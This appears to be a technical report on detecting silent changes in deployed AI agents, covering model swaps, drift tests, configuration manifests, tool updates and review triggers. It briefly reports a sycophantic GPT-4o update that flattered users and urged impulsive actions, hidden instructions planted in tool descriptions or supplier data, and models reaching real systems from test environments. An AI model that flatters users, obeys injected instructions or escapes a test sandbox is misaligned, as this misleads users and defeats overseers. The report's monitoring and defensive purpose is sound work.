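The provider may change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. For example, the provider might train the model further to block a newly discovered attack and run the new weights under the old name. It might also quantize the weights, storing each number with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run but alters some of its answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models and found that only two disclosed an optimisation that could change the answers.

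A provider can also redirect requests for one model to an entirely different one. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. It recorded the change in a public changelog, but a customer who didn't read it could have kept requesting the old name. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detected the switch from the answers (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026).

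Identical weights can give different answers on different hardware or software. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the number in each batch can slightly alter the calculations. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitoring system that flagged a change at the host Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

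Finally, many products add instructions that users never see. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered hidden instructions. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

### What providers have reported

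On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began reversing the update three days later. Willison (2025) notes in *2nd May 2025* that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had received a total of five major updates since its launch. OpenAI also planned to revise the model's hidden instructions, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and this fix could change the model's behaviour again without changing its name.

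Before releasing the update, OpenAI got good results from offline evaluations and a limited trial with users, although expert testers thought the behaviour "felt slightly off", according to the forum summary *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*. A company's own tests could miss a similar change. If the purchasing agent became more agreeable, it might give in to employees who insist that an exception applies to them, and a test set in which nobody argues wouldn't reveal this. However, OpenAI updated the model in ChatGPT, and a company that called a dated version of GPT-4o directly may never have received the update.

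Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes accidental changes. Between August and early September 2025, three faults intermittently made Claude's answers worse. InfoQ (2025) locates them in the infrastructure, request routing and code compilation, and reports that they at first looked like normal variation. One affected some Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, according to a status notice quoted in Willison's *9th September 2025* (2025). At the peak, faults affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, as Chauvin and colleagues report. Some customers suspected that Anthropic was saving money at busy times, but it denied ever reducing quality because of demand, in a passage quoted in Willison's *17th September 2025* (2025).

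Intermittent faults are hard to detect with a few test questions. If a fault affects 1% of requests at random and the company sends 15 test questions a day, the chance that it affects at least one of them is 14%. At 16% of requests, the chance rises to 93%, but on average only two or three of the 15 answers would be affected, and the company could easily mistake those for ordinary variation.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, shows how much a model can change from one version to the next. According to Leshin and colleagues' summary, it found substantial shifts in the accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over several months. The study is often cited as evidence of silent change, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the versions were openly different, so it isn't evidence that a pinned version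 changes without notice.

### Comparing old and new answers

To look for unannounced changes, a company writes a fixed set of probe prompts and, on the day it accepts the agent, collects several answers to each. It then sends the same prompts on a schedule, with the same settings and account, and stores the new answers with their dates. The purchasing company should send these probes to the model without connecting it to the purchasing system, so that a test can't approve anything.

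Detecting an unannounced model change requires a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution, meaning the same possible answers with the same probabilities. Checking whether the answers are identical doesn't work, because models vary their wording even when nothing has changed.

Gao and colleagues compare two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they contain the same token (a word or piece of a word). If k is that count, the distance between the old and new answers is:

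D = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) - 2 × average k(old, new)

If the model hasn't changed, a new answer should match an old one about as well as two old ones match each other, so D is close to zero. If it has changed, answers usually match better within the old set and within the new set than between the two, and D is positive.

The company then has to decide how large D must be to count as a change, which it can do with a permutation test. A program pools the old and new answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates D, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If only ten random splits give a D at least as large as the original, chance alone would produce such a difference about 1% of the time. A company that raises an alarm whenever this figure is 1% or lower accepts a false-alarm rate of 1%.

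In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia, collecting an average of ten answers to each. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the median detection rate was 77.4% for models that had been quantized or that added a hidden watermark to their text. The test caught every swap between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of swaps between closely related Llama models. It also detected extra training on code more than half the time, even though the prompts were unrelated to code.

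Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (access points to a model at a particular provider) in summer 2024 and found that 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta had released. Prompts involving code and general instructions exposed more differences than the Wikipedia passages did, so the purchasing company should probably include some invented purchase requests among its probes. If its model's weights aren't public, the company can only compare the provider's answers with earlier ones. A fault already present on the day of acceptance would affect both sets and go unnoticed.

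At the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues used in 2025, 250 short answers of this kind cost about 16 cents, so a daily test would cost about $60 a year. Prompts that include the agent's full instructions would cost more.

Leshin and colleagues use 800 requests per check, each a few tokens long. Their system converts the answers into numerical vectors, measures the distance between the old and new sets, and adds up the evidence over successive checks. It can therefore detect a small but lasting change that no single check would confirm. In their trials, it flagged a different model, version, serving program or quantization level at the next check. It needed 18 checks to flag a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

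### Cheaper tests and how often they find changes

A model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it picks one, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These log probabilities contain more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token of output and record the log probabilities. They repeat this several times in each of two periods, average each token's log probability within each period, and then average the absolute differences between the periods across tokens. They again use a permutation test to check whether the result could be due to chance.

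They compared methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5. Log probabilities scored 0.915, and Gao and colleagues' older method scored 0.670. Sending each prompt once an hour for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $146 with the older method.

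Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If all of these changes were material, an agent reviewed only once a year would spend about a third of its time running on a model that had changed since its last review. Nobody confirmed the changes. Two providers declined to share details, although one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly, and two others did not reply.

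The rate for the purchasing company's model could be much lower. All but three of the suspected changes affected models with public weights, which many companies host. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes in the equivalent of 6.9 years of monitoring, but that is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year.

B3IT, a 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues, detects model changes from the answers alone. It doesn't need log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. The method looks for prompts where two words are nearly tied as the model's most likely first word. At temperature zero a model normally repeats its top choice, but on these prompts its first word varies. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then gives only one of the two words.

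The program finds such prompts by sending many short random ones three times each and keeping those that get different answers. Chauvin and colleagues then used five prompts, with 50 reference answers to each and three new answers per check. On a similar set of altered models, this method scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks, while the best competing method that used only answers scored 0.88 and cost $67. They also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including the Together AI redirect. Most of these endpoints were cheap, so the higher rate may not apply elsewhere.

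B3IT works best at the lowest temperature, which customers can no longer set on some of the newest models. A company using these models may have to pay to compare longer answers instead.

### False alarms

Frequent testing produces many false alarms. For example, if a company tests 50 agents daily at a 1% false-alarm rate, about 180 of its 18,250 tests a year will raise an alarm even if no model changes, or roughly one every two days. If each agent also has an average of 0.86 real changes a year and the tests catch them all, there will be 43 genuine alarms. Fewer than one alarm in five would be genuine, and the staff who investigate them might soon stop taking alarms seriously.

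The company can reduce false alarms without making the tests less sensitive. If the 50 agents use only five models from the same providers, it can test each model once a day and expect about 18 false alarms a year. It can also repeat a failed test with fresh answers before alerting anyone. If the original and the repeat each have a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, the 50 daily tests would produce about two confirmed false alarms a year. Heavy traffic could affect both tests if they run close together, so waiting several hours is safer, though an intermittent fault may have disappeared by then.

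A stricter threshold also reduces false alarms but misses more small changes. In their 2025 monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change only when the difference exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and passed a fixed minimum.

Some endpoints vary so much that even correct alarms are useless. When Leshin and colleagues monitored Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct in November 2025, nearly every check at the host DeepInfra signalled a change, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, showed none. A company that gets alarms this often would do better to change hosts than to investigate each one.

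### Drift in recorded reasoning and actions

Because probe prompts stay the same, a change in the answers suggests that the provider changed something. But probes don't show how an agent handles real work, where requests and documents also change. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, found that the quality of a deployed interviewing agent varied even between logged changes.

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose monitoring the reasoning a model writes before each action. Their example is a credit agent whose approval rate stays at 73% while its reasons for approving applications change. The approval rate alone would not reveal this change, which an attacker might exploit.

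Their method converts each piece of written reasoning into a vector with an embedding model, software that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. During testing, the organisation averages the vectors from reasoning that it has certified as a baseline. It needs at least 500 examples for Tier 1 agents, 200 for Tier 2 and 50 for Tier 3, and people must check at least a tenth of them. In use, a program averages the vectors from the latest 100 tasks. If g is the baseline average and p the recent one, the drift is:

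D = 1 - (g · p)/(|g| |p|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two averages. D is 0 when they point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

The averages of two different samples will differ by chance, so the organisation needs a threshold that allows for this. Narayanan and Nagaraj use a matched bootstrap. For a Tier 1 agent, a program draws 500 vectors at random from the tested examples, returning each to the pool after drawing it. It draws another 100 in the same way, averages each sample and calculates D. It repeats this 1,000 times and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the results exceed. They call the bootstrap "matched" because it uses the same sample sizes as the real comparison.

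A simpler method would set the threshold by splitting the 500 examples into two halves and measuring the distance between their averages. In the simulation, that threshold flagged unchanged Tier 1 agents roughly 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The random error in each average shrinks as the sample grows. For two halves of 250, the combined error is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250, or 0.008, but for the real comparison it is 1/500 + 1/100, or 0.012. Random errors largely even out across the vectors' 128 dimensions, so D stays close to its expected value. Because that value is 50% higher in the real comparison than between the two halves, most unchanged agents exceed the threshold.

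If D is above the threshold but no more than 1.5 times it, the agent keeps working while a person reads a sample of its recent reasoning. If D is higher, or the review exceeds its time limit (two days for Tier 1, five for Tier 2 and 14 for Tier 3), the organisation suspends the agent until it passes the full tests again. Most false alarms should then require only some reading.

At 200 requests a week, the purchasing agent completes 104 separate sets of 100 requests a year. The recommended false-alarm rates of 1% for Tier 2 and 10% for Tier 3 would therefore cause about one unnecessary review a year in Tier 2 and about ten in Tier 3, which seems a lot for the lowest-risk tier.

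The results come from a simulation that used synthetic vectors rather than reasoning produced by a language model. The monitor passed all ten unchanged agents and flagged all seven with artificial drift, but that drift was 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold, so the simulation provides little evidence about gradual changes. The threshold also relies on real requests resembling those used in testing, so a year-end rush of software renewals could cause an alarm even if the agent handled them correctly.

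A model's written reasoning may also not reflect the computation that produced its decision. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge this, citing research in which models' explanations omitted features of the input that had influenced their answers. They treat drift in the reasoning as grounds for review and would also keep testing outputs. Some services don't show the reasoning.

Actions are easier to verify. Narayanan and Nagaraj would log every tool call, its result and the final output. The purchasing company could use this log to count how often the agent refers a request or approves several similar orders in a row. If the agent normally refers 20% of its 200 weekly requests, random variation alone would produce between about 29 and 51 referrals in 19 weeks out of 20, so a week with 60 would be worth investigating. If the probes show no change that week, the company should first check whether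 the requests or policy documents have changed.

### What a detected difference says about harm

A statistical test can show that a model's answers have changed, but not whether they have become worse. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on coding problems. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues detected a change at the host Chutes that altered the text of the tokens but not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial difference in how the software split text into tokens.

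Conversely, a serious change can leave a model's answers to the probes unchanged. Someone might tamper with a model so that it misbehaves only when it reads a particular phrase, which general probes are unlikely to contain. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the method of Gao and colleagues to check services that claimed to offer well-known models. It warns that passing the test doesn't certify that a service supplies the right model, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

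After confirming a difference, the purchasing company should rerun its acceptance requests to find out whether the agent's decisions have changed. A buyer has to approve every request during the review, which is manageable for a few confirmed differences a year, but not every time a daily test raises an alarm.

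## Changes in tools, permissions, data, users and threats

An agent's decisions can change even if its model stays the same. Someone may edit its instructions, a supplier may update a tool, or employees may start asking for things nobody tested. *Statement 23* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI lists a change of context or operational setting among the things to consider when evaluating a model.

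How a company can notice such a change depends on where it shows up. Software can detect edits to instructions, tools and permissions by comparing current files and settings with the accepted versions. The company can see shifts in requests and users only if it measures them. New attacks, new laws and faults in the original tests arise outside the company's systems, so someone has to hear about them.

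### How much the surroundings matter

Changing only an agent's instructions can make a large difference. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift*, kept the model, tools and harness of a simulated telecom support agent fixed while software revised its instructions ten times. Each revision was intended to correct the agent's failures on 42 practice tasks. The agent also attempted 66 other tasks three times each, and a task counted as solved only if all three attempts succeeded.

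With its original instructions, the agent solved 9% of these tasks. A revision method that checked related rules for contradictions and repetition raised this to 66% after ten revisions. Without those checks, the same method reached 46% after six revisions but fell to 25% after ten. A company that accepted the agent after the sixth of these unchecked revisions would, four revisions later, have been running one that solved about half as many tasks, even though each revision was meant to improve it. These figures are averages of five runs that varied widely, with one model and one kind of work.

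Tool updates can also lower performance. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 201 tasks using 123 tool servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent. A language model then revised the tools in five rounds while preserving their original functions, and the agents repeated the tasks. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by less than half a point, and three weaker models did not get worse.

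Among three leading models, adding a tool lowered scores by about 1.0 point and rewording a tool's description lowered them by 0.8, while removing a tool lowered them by only 0.1. In one case, the description of a train-ticket search tool was changed to include a note that another tool could look up station codes. The agent had previously found all the trains between two cities, but after the change it looked up station codes and searched for trains between only two stations.

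These figures may overstate the harm from ordinary updates, because the tasks had to be solvable with the original tools. Liu and colleagues also tested models on 50 older versions of real servers, and the three leading models scored 4% to 12% lower on them than on the current versions. The tasks were probably written for the current tools. If so, the result suggests that agents do best with the tools a task was designed around, not that newer tools are worse.

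What a page shows an agent can also affect whether it succeeds. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that booked clinic appointments through a website. After the agent had read where a session would take place, the software changed the location without announcing it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks when the confirmation page showed nothing extra, in 2 when the page included a reminder to check, and in 15 when the page showed the new location.

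The location changed in all three conditions, so the experiment measures the effect of the page, not of the change itself. In a similar test with insurance claims, the instructions referred to the policy in force at approval, and Opus 5 got all ten claims right without help. Claude Sonnet 5 got one right without help and nine when the page displayed the current policy, but that difference is not statistically significant after correction for all the tests in the paper. If a redesign of the purchasing system removed the current price from its confirmation page, the purchasing agent might likewise start approving outdated prices.

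### The configuration manifest

A configuration manifest lists everything in the accepted configuration in a form that software can check. A company can build and use one in five steps:

1. List the model and settings, instructions, tools with their descriptions and inputs, permissions, spending limits, connected agents, data sources and memory settings. A program should read these from the running system, because a design document may be out of date.
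2. Put each item into a standard form. The program sorts lists, removes meaningless spaces and leaves out anything that changes by design, such as today's date in the instructions.
3. Compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of each item with a common method such as SHA-256. Separate hashes show which item changed, and a saved copy of the text shows how.
4. Store the hashes with the acceptance record, where people who can edit the agent cannot edit them.
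5. Recompute the hashes every time the agent starts and compare them with the stored ones. If they differ, the program alerts the owner or suspends the agent, depending on the item.

Suppose that in June the purchasing department connects a supplier database so that the agent can check whether a supplier is reputable. At the next start, the comparison might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

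| Item | Accepted on 1 March | Found in June | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | 4c1e | 4c1e | Match |
| Instructions | a07f | d952 | Changed: a paragraph on checking suppliers |
| Tools | 91b3 | 6e08 | Changed: supplier search added |
| Permissions | 5d2a | c3f7 | Changed: may read the supplier database |
| Approval limit | $1,000 | $1,000 | Match |
| Connected agents | None | None | Match |
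| Data sources | 7e44 | 1ba9 | Changed: supplier database added |
| Memory | Off | Off | Match |

One business decision has changed four of the eight items, which starts a review under the company's record. The review is warranted because suppliers may write some of the text in the database. The acceptance test only covered instructions hidden in purchase requests, so nobody knows whether the agent would obey instructions hidden in a supplier's entry.

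Hashes work best for items that rarely change. The company can hash each document in the policy library, but a supplier database may change daily, so a hash of its contents would almost never match. It makes more sense to hash the database's address and list of fields, and to check the contents in other ways.

Comparing content can reveal outdated evidence that an expiry date misses. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) examined 18,543 verdicts from a security scanner that reads short descriptions of tool servers. In 747 cases, the publisher no longer used the description the scanner had judged, but only 13 of those verdicts had expired. About half of the 747 were outdated from the start because the scanner was reading old copies. A company should therefore hash the exact content its test ran on. Bharti's first count included 34 false alarms caused by stray spaces, which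 is why the standard form in step 2 matters.

### Tools that change after approval

Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Each MCP server publishes the name, description and permitted inputs of every tool it offers. The server's owner can change these after a customer has approved the tool.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) studied the protocol's public registry. Of 8,900 servers with more than one version, 41% had changed what they advertised without changing any identifier, mostly by rewording a description. The study also found that 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but a customer couldn't tell a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't include tool definitions, so a manifest program has to request them from the server itself. The program should also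 record the server's address.

Some updates give an agent new powers without breaking anything that already works. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes a tool for running commands on a computer that gained an optional input for choosing the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, but a safety rule written for one shell no longer controlled what the agent could run. The purchasing agent would face a similar problem if its approval tool gained an optional delivery address.

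Ameur and colleagues examined 604 releases of 39 servers from January 2025 to September 2026 and counted how often four rules would have asked a user to approve an existing tool again:

| The user must approve again when | Requests for approval | What the rule lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the tool's definition changes | 2,004 | Nothing visible in the definition |
| The permitted inputs change | 1,197 | Reworded descriptions |
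| Calls that used to work might fail | 617 | Reworded descriptions and 412 changes that permit something new |
| The inputs permit something new, or the software can't tell | 645 | Reworded descriptions and stricter inputs |

At least 76 of the 412 changes affected an input that controls what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. They were concentrated in a few servers. A company would also need fewer reviews than the table suggests, because one release can change dozens of tools at once.

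The last rule is triggered about a third as often as the strictest one, partly because it leaves out descriptions. Leaving them out is reasonable when the only concern is what the agent can do, but Liu and colleagues found that reworded descriptions were among the changes that lowered scores most. The purchasing company could monitor the whole definition, suspending a tool that permits something new but only rerunning some tests when a description changes.

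The company probably can't leave this to the software that runs the agent. Ameur and colleagues looked at eight products that connect agents to tools or scan those tools. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asks for approval again when a tool's permitted inputs widen. The code editor VS Code, for instance, identifies a tool by its name, so an earlier approval still applies after the inputs widen. A server can also announce a new tool list while an agent is working, so if an agent runs for days, the company needs to compare the tools at that moment as well as at the start.

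### When the definition stays the same

A tool's behavior can change even when its definition doesn't. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives the example of DBHub, a database tool. Version 0.22.2 altered a database in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call, even though the input description was identical in both versions. Recording the version number would have revealed this change.

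Version numbers aren't always enough to detect a change in a tool. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical test calls to tools on 16 servers over more than two months. Seven tools began to give different answers although every recorded server version stayed the same. One of them reports current conditions, so its answers should change. Three other tools seemed to drift only because of the measurement setup.

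The purchasing company could run a few of its own test calls each morning. It might search the policy library for a rule with a known answer, and try to approve a $1,001 request in a test copy of the purchasing system, which should refuse. Levy and Berger propose a "readiness contract" of this kind for an agent that extracts information from documents. It requires that the sources are reachable, test searches return current material, tools return the expected fields, the output has the right structure and the agent still has an owner. An item that nobody can verify counts as unknown, not as a pass. They tried the idea on only six scenarios of their own, so it is uncertain how many real failures it would catch.

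### Measuring changes in the work

The company can use its logs of requests and tool calls to measure changes in what employees ask for, since no settings file records these changes. Its purchasing records go back to before it had an agent.

Some thresholds follow directly from the acceptance. The company accepted the agent for head-office staff and tested it only in English, so the evidence doesn't cover requests from a factory or in Spanish. Software can send the first few such requests to a buyer and start a review if they become regular.

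For the mix of tasks, the company can compare each category's share of requests this week, q, with its share in the period before acceptance, p:

D = ½ × the sum of |p - q| over all categories

Suppose office equipment has fallen from 50% of requests to 35%, software has risen from 30% to 50%, and safety equipment has fallen from 20% to 15%. D is 0.20, so a fifth of the requests would have to change category to restore the old mix. To set a threshold, the company calculates D for each of the 52 weeks before acceptance and picks a value that D exceeded in only one of them. Ordinary variation should then cause roughly one alarm a year. The same calculation works for the mix of departments that send requests.

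A simple threshold for volume is the busiest week of the previous year. Volume matters partly because, if people review the same number of decisions each week, they check a smaller share as volume rises. If the agent refers a fifth of requests and approves the rest, the buyer who reads 20 approvals a week checks one in eight at 200 weekly requests, but only one in 24 at 600.

The company's record already sets the threshold for human overrides at more than 2 of the 20 approvals sampled each week. In the acceptance test, the agent decided 3% of requests wrongly. If 3% of its approvals are also wrong and the buyer catches them all, the chance of more than two overrides in a week is 2.1%, or about one false alarm a year. If the error rate rose to 10%, that chance would be 32%, so detection would take about three weeks on average, during which the agent would decide about 600 requests. The measure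 also depends on the buyer, who may come to trust the agent and read less carefully. Occasionally adding an approval known to be wrong to the sample would test for this.

Failed and refused tool calls need separate counts. Failures often mean a system is down or its interface has changed. Refusals mean the agent tried to do something its permissions forbid, such as an approval above $1,000. If refusals have averaged one a week, five or more would occur by chance in only about one week in 270, so five is a sensible weekly threshold.

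The company should keep the period before acceptance as its baseline until it accepts the agent again. If it compared each week only with the previous few weeks, a gradual shift might never trigger an alarm. It should also limit the number of measures it tracks, because each one adds false alarms.

### News from outside, including faulty tests

A new attack can make an agent unsafe even if the agent and its work haven't changed. Someone, probably in the security team, has to read advisories and reports of incidents at other firms and check whether the agent has the component that the attack exploits. If every agent has a manifest, that check is a quick search. If the purchasing agent is exposed, the testers can add the new attack to their 50 requests with hidden instructions and run the whole set again.

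The most publicized attacks are not necessarily the ones that matter most. "Tool poisoning", in which someone hides instructions in a tool's description, is much discussed, but Kraishan's scan of 14,353 servers found no obvious cases. The scan could not detect disguised ones. It also suggested that a far more ordinary weakness, exposure to the network without proper authentication, affected about 7% of the servers.

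The company's lawyers are the natural source of information about changes in the law. For example, a new rule might require a person to approve certain purchases, and decisions that counted as correct in the acceptance test would then be wrong.

Sometimes new information shows that the original test was faulty. According to a commentary in SC Media, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in 2026 and found three cases in which models had reached real systems from a test environment. OpenAI reported that a supposedly isolated environment was connected to the internet. Irregular, an outside testing company, traced its customers' disclosures to the same fault in one test scenario, so a single mistake by a tester can affect several customers.

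Less dramatic faults may be common. Kadu and colleagues found 11 defects in their own test software, seven of which affected runs they had already scored. The purchasing company's test software could have had a similar defect that removed the hidden instructions from its 50 requests before the model received them. The agent would then have passed without facing any attacks. When the testers discovered this, every hash in the manifest would still match, but the company would have no evidence that the agent resists such attacks.

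The company should therefore add a trigger to its record, so that a review starts when anyone finds a fault in a test that supported the acceptance. To know whether a fault matters, the company needs a record of each test run, including the date, the version of the test environment, its network access, and the settings of the model and its safeguards. The SC Media commentary recommends that contracts with outside testers require notice of a serious fault in any environment the customer's tests used, even if the tester discovers it while working for someone else. The customer should also be able to ask which of its past runs the fault affected.

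### Practical triggers

Most of these triggers need few resources to run once someone has set them up. The staff time needed to investigate alarms is usually the larger burden.

| Trigger | Data source | Cost | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, permissions, limits or memory settings differ from the accepted ones | Configuration manifest | Low | Items missing from the manifest |
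| A tool's definition, version or address changes | Tool server | Low to run, but some suppliers update often | Different behaviour under the same definition and version |
| A test call gives an unexpected answer | Daily test calls | Low to moderate | Functions that the calls don't cover |
| Someone adds a data source or revises a policy | Manifest and document hashes | Low | False or malicious entries in data that changes daily |
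| The mix of tasks, users or languages shifts | Request log | Moderate, because someone has to define categories | New kinds of request within an old category |
| Volume exceeds the past year's maximum | Request log | Very low | Harder requests at the same volume |
| The buyer overturns more than 2 of 20 approvals | Weekly sample | The buyer's time | Rare errors, and a buyer who trusts the agent too much |
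| Failed or refused tool calls increase | Tool log | Low | Harmful calls that succeed |
| An attack, incident or new law affects the agent | Advisories, news, lawyers | A few hours of staff time a month | Attacks that nobody has published |
| Someone finds a fault in an acceptance test | Notices from testers, records of test runs | Record-keeping and contract terms | Faults that nobody has discovered |

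## Deciding whether a change is material

The triggers above could start reviews of the purchasing agent far too often for the company to run full tests each time. The finance director therefore has to decide which changes undermine the evidence for accepting the agent. She will probably decide better if the company writes down most of the reasoning before a change occurs.

### Testing everything, or deciding on the day

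The simplest rule is to retest an agent after any change. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends this for changes to instructions, knowledge bases, tools and models. Narayanan and Nagaraj's software suspends an agent whenever its instructions no longer match the registered hash, even if someone has only corrected a spelling mistake.

A buyer approves every request during a review. If reviews took the full 10 working days and something changed every two weeks, the agent would never approve anything on its own. Urgent fixes would also have to wait. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses US government agencies, warns that a full process for every minor model adjustment would freeze deployment.

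The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) met the same objection in 2011, when it issued new guidance on which changes to a medical device require a new submission. Manufacturers claimed that submissions would increase exponentially, and Congress withdrew the guidance in 2012, according to the law firm Sidley (2017). The manufacturers had an obvious interest in making this prediction, and after the withdrawal nobody could check it.

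A strict rule also gives staff a reason to hide changes. If every edit leads to two weeks of manual approvals, the purchasing department might describe a new rule as a correction, or put it in a policy document instead of the instructions. A factory might send its requests through a head-office account, a change that wouldn't appear in any configuration manifest.

Waiting to decide until a change comes up has different problems. The person describing the change is often the one who wants it, and may have a deadline. People may also judge a change by how big it looks, which is a poor guide to its effects. In *CASPER* (2026), a study of regression testing, a model change made a coding agent worse on 13 of 52 groups of tests, while a revision of its instructions, mainly about when and how to submit finished work, made it worse on 28.

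Aviation has a better criterion. Under DO-330, a standard for software tools used in certifying aircraft, engineers must requalify a tool if a change affects how its outputs relate to the certification objectives. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that the apparent size of the change is irrelevant.

### Five questions about a change

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates changes that could affect what an agent should be allowed to do from those that, on examination, actually do. The change can come from outside the agent. For example, a trading agent tested in calm markets may deserve less freedom during a crash, even though nobody has touched its model or tools. A trigger finds changes that could matter, and the finance director can then ask five questions about each:

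1. What changed? The answer should describe what the agent can now read, decide or do that it couldn't before.
2. Which claim in the acceptance relied on the part that changed?
3. How bad could an error be?
4. Could the company undo it?
5. Which test would show the problem?

The purchasing agent's acceptance rests on four claims: it decides at least 95% of requests correctly, it doesn't obey hidden instructions, it can't approve anything above $1,000, and the buyer's weekly sample would reveal a rise in errors. In June the company connected the agent to a supplier database. This affects the claim about hidden instructions, because the acceptance test covered only instructions hidden in purchase requests. Instructions hidden in the database could lead to wrongful approvals of up to $1,000 each, and the company might not be able to cancel every order. The company could test for this with fifty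 supplier entries that contain hidden instructions. The change is therefore material, even though it gave the agent no new power to act.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a way to make part of this decision in advance. For each piece of evidence, the organisation records which components it depends on and how much. When a component changes, the organisation looks up the result:

| How much the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
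|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Somewhat | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the evidence can support the existing approval only until a set deadline, and can't support expanding the agent's authority. Evidence with no recorded dependencies needs retesting after anything larger than a patch, so nobody benefits from leaving the record blank. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) similarly allows an organisation to reuse evidence only after confirming that every dependency is unchanged.

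Srivastava's scheme has no empirical validation, and someone still has to classify each change as patch, minor or major. The *CASPER* result shows how easily they could misclassify one. The company should base the label on what the change lets the agent do, not on how many words or files it touches.

Srivastava sorts actions into four classes by how easily an error can be undone: no external effect, automatically reversible, reversible with effort or compensation, and irreversible. Searching the policy library has no external effect. Approving a monitor purchase is reversible with effort if the supplier accepts returns, while approving a non-refundable software licence is irreversible.

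Choosing the right test is easy when a permission changes but hard when the model is new or the instructions are revised. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of one organisation's agent, notes that you can't tell directly from a change to an agent which benchmark questions it affects. Old logs may not help either. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that 7,200 logged runs weren't enough to decide whether to adopt either of two stricter safety rules, because the logs didn't show what the agent would do after a refusal. When nobody can tell which results a change might affect, the company needs a broad test.

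### A cheap comparison before the full test

A company can sometimes use a quick check to decide whether it needs a lengthy test. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, propose this for agents that choose among hundreds of tools. A search program called a retriever first lists the ten tools whose descriptions best match the request, and the model then picks one.

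The full test measures how well the agent copes with misleading tools. Each trial lasts ten rounds. In every round, another language model adds five misleading tools to the pool, based on the agent's previous choice. In one version, the added tools have authoritative labels such as "official" but don't do the job. In another, they are near-copies of a suitable tool that push it off the list. A trial succeeds only if the agent picks a suitable tool in all ten rounds.

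After 1,000 trials, Yeon and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the success rate. If 170 trials succeed, the bound is about 0.19, meaning they can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 19%. A lower figure is worse, but even a high one wouldn't prove that the agent is reliable, because the true rate could be below it.

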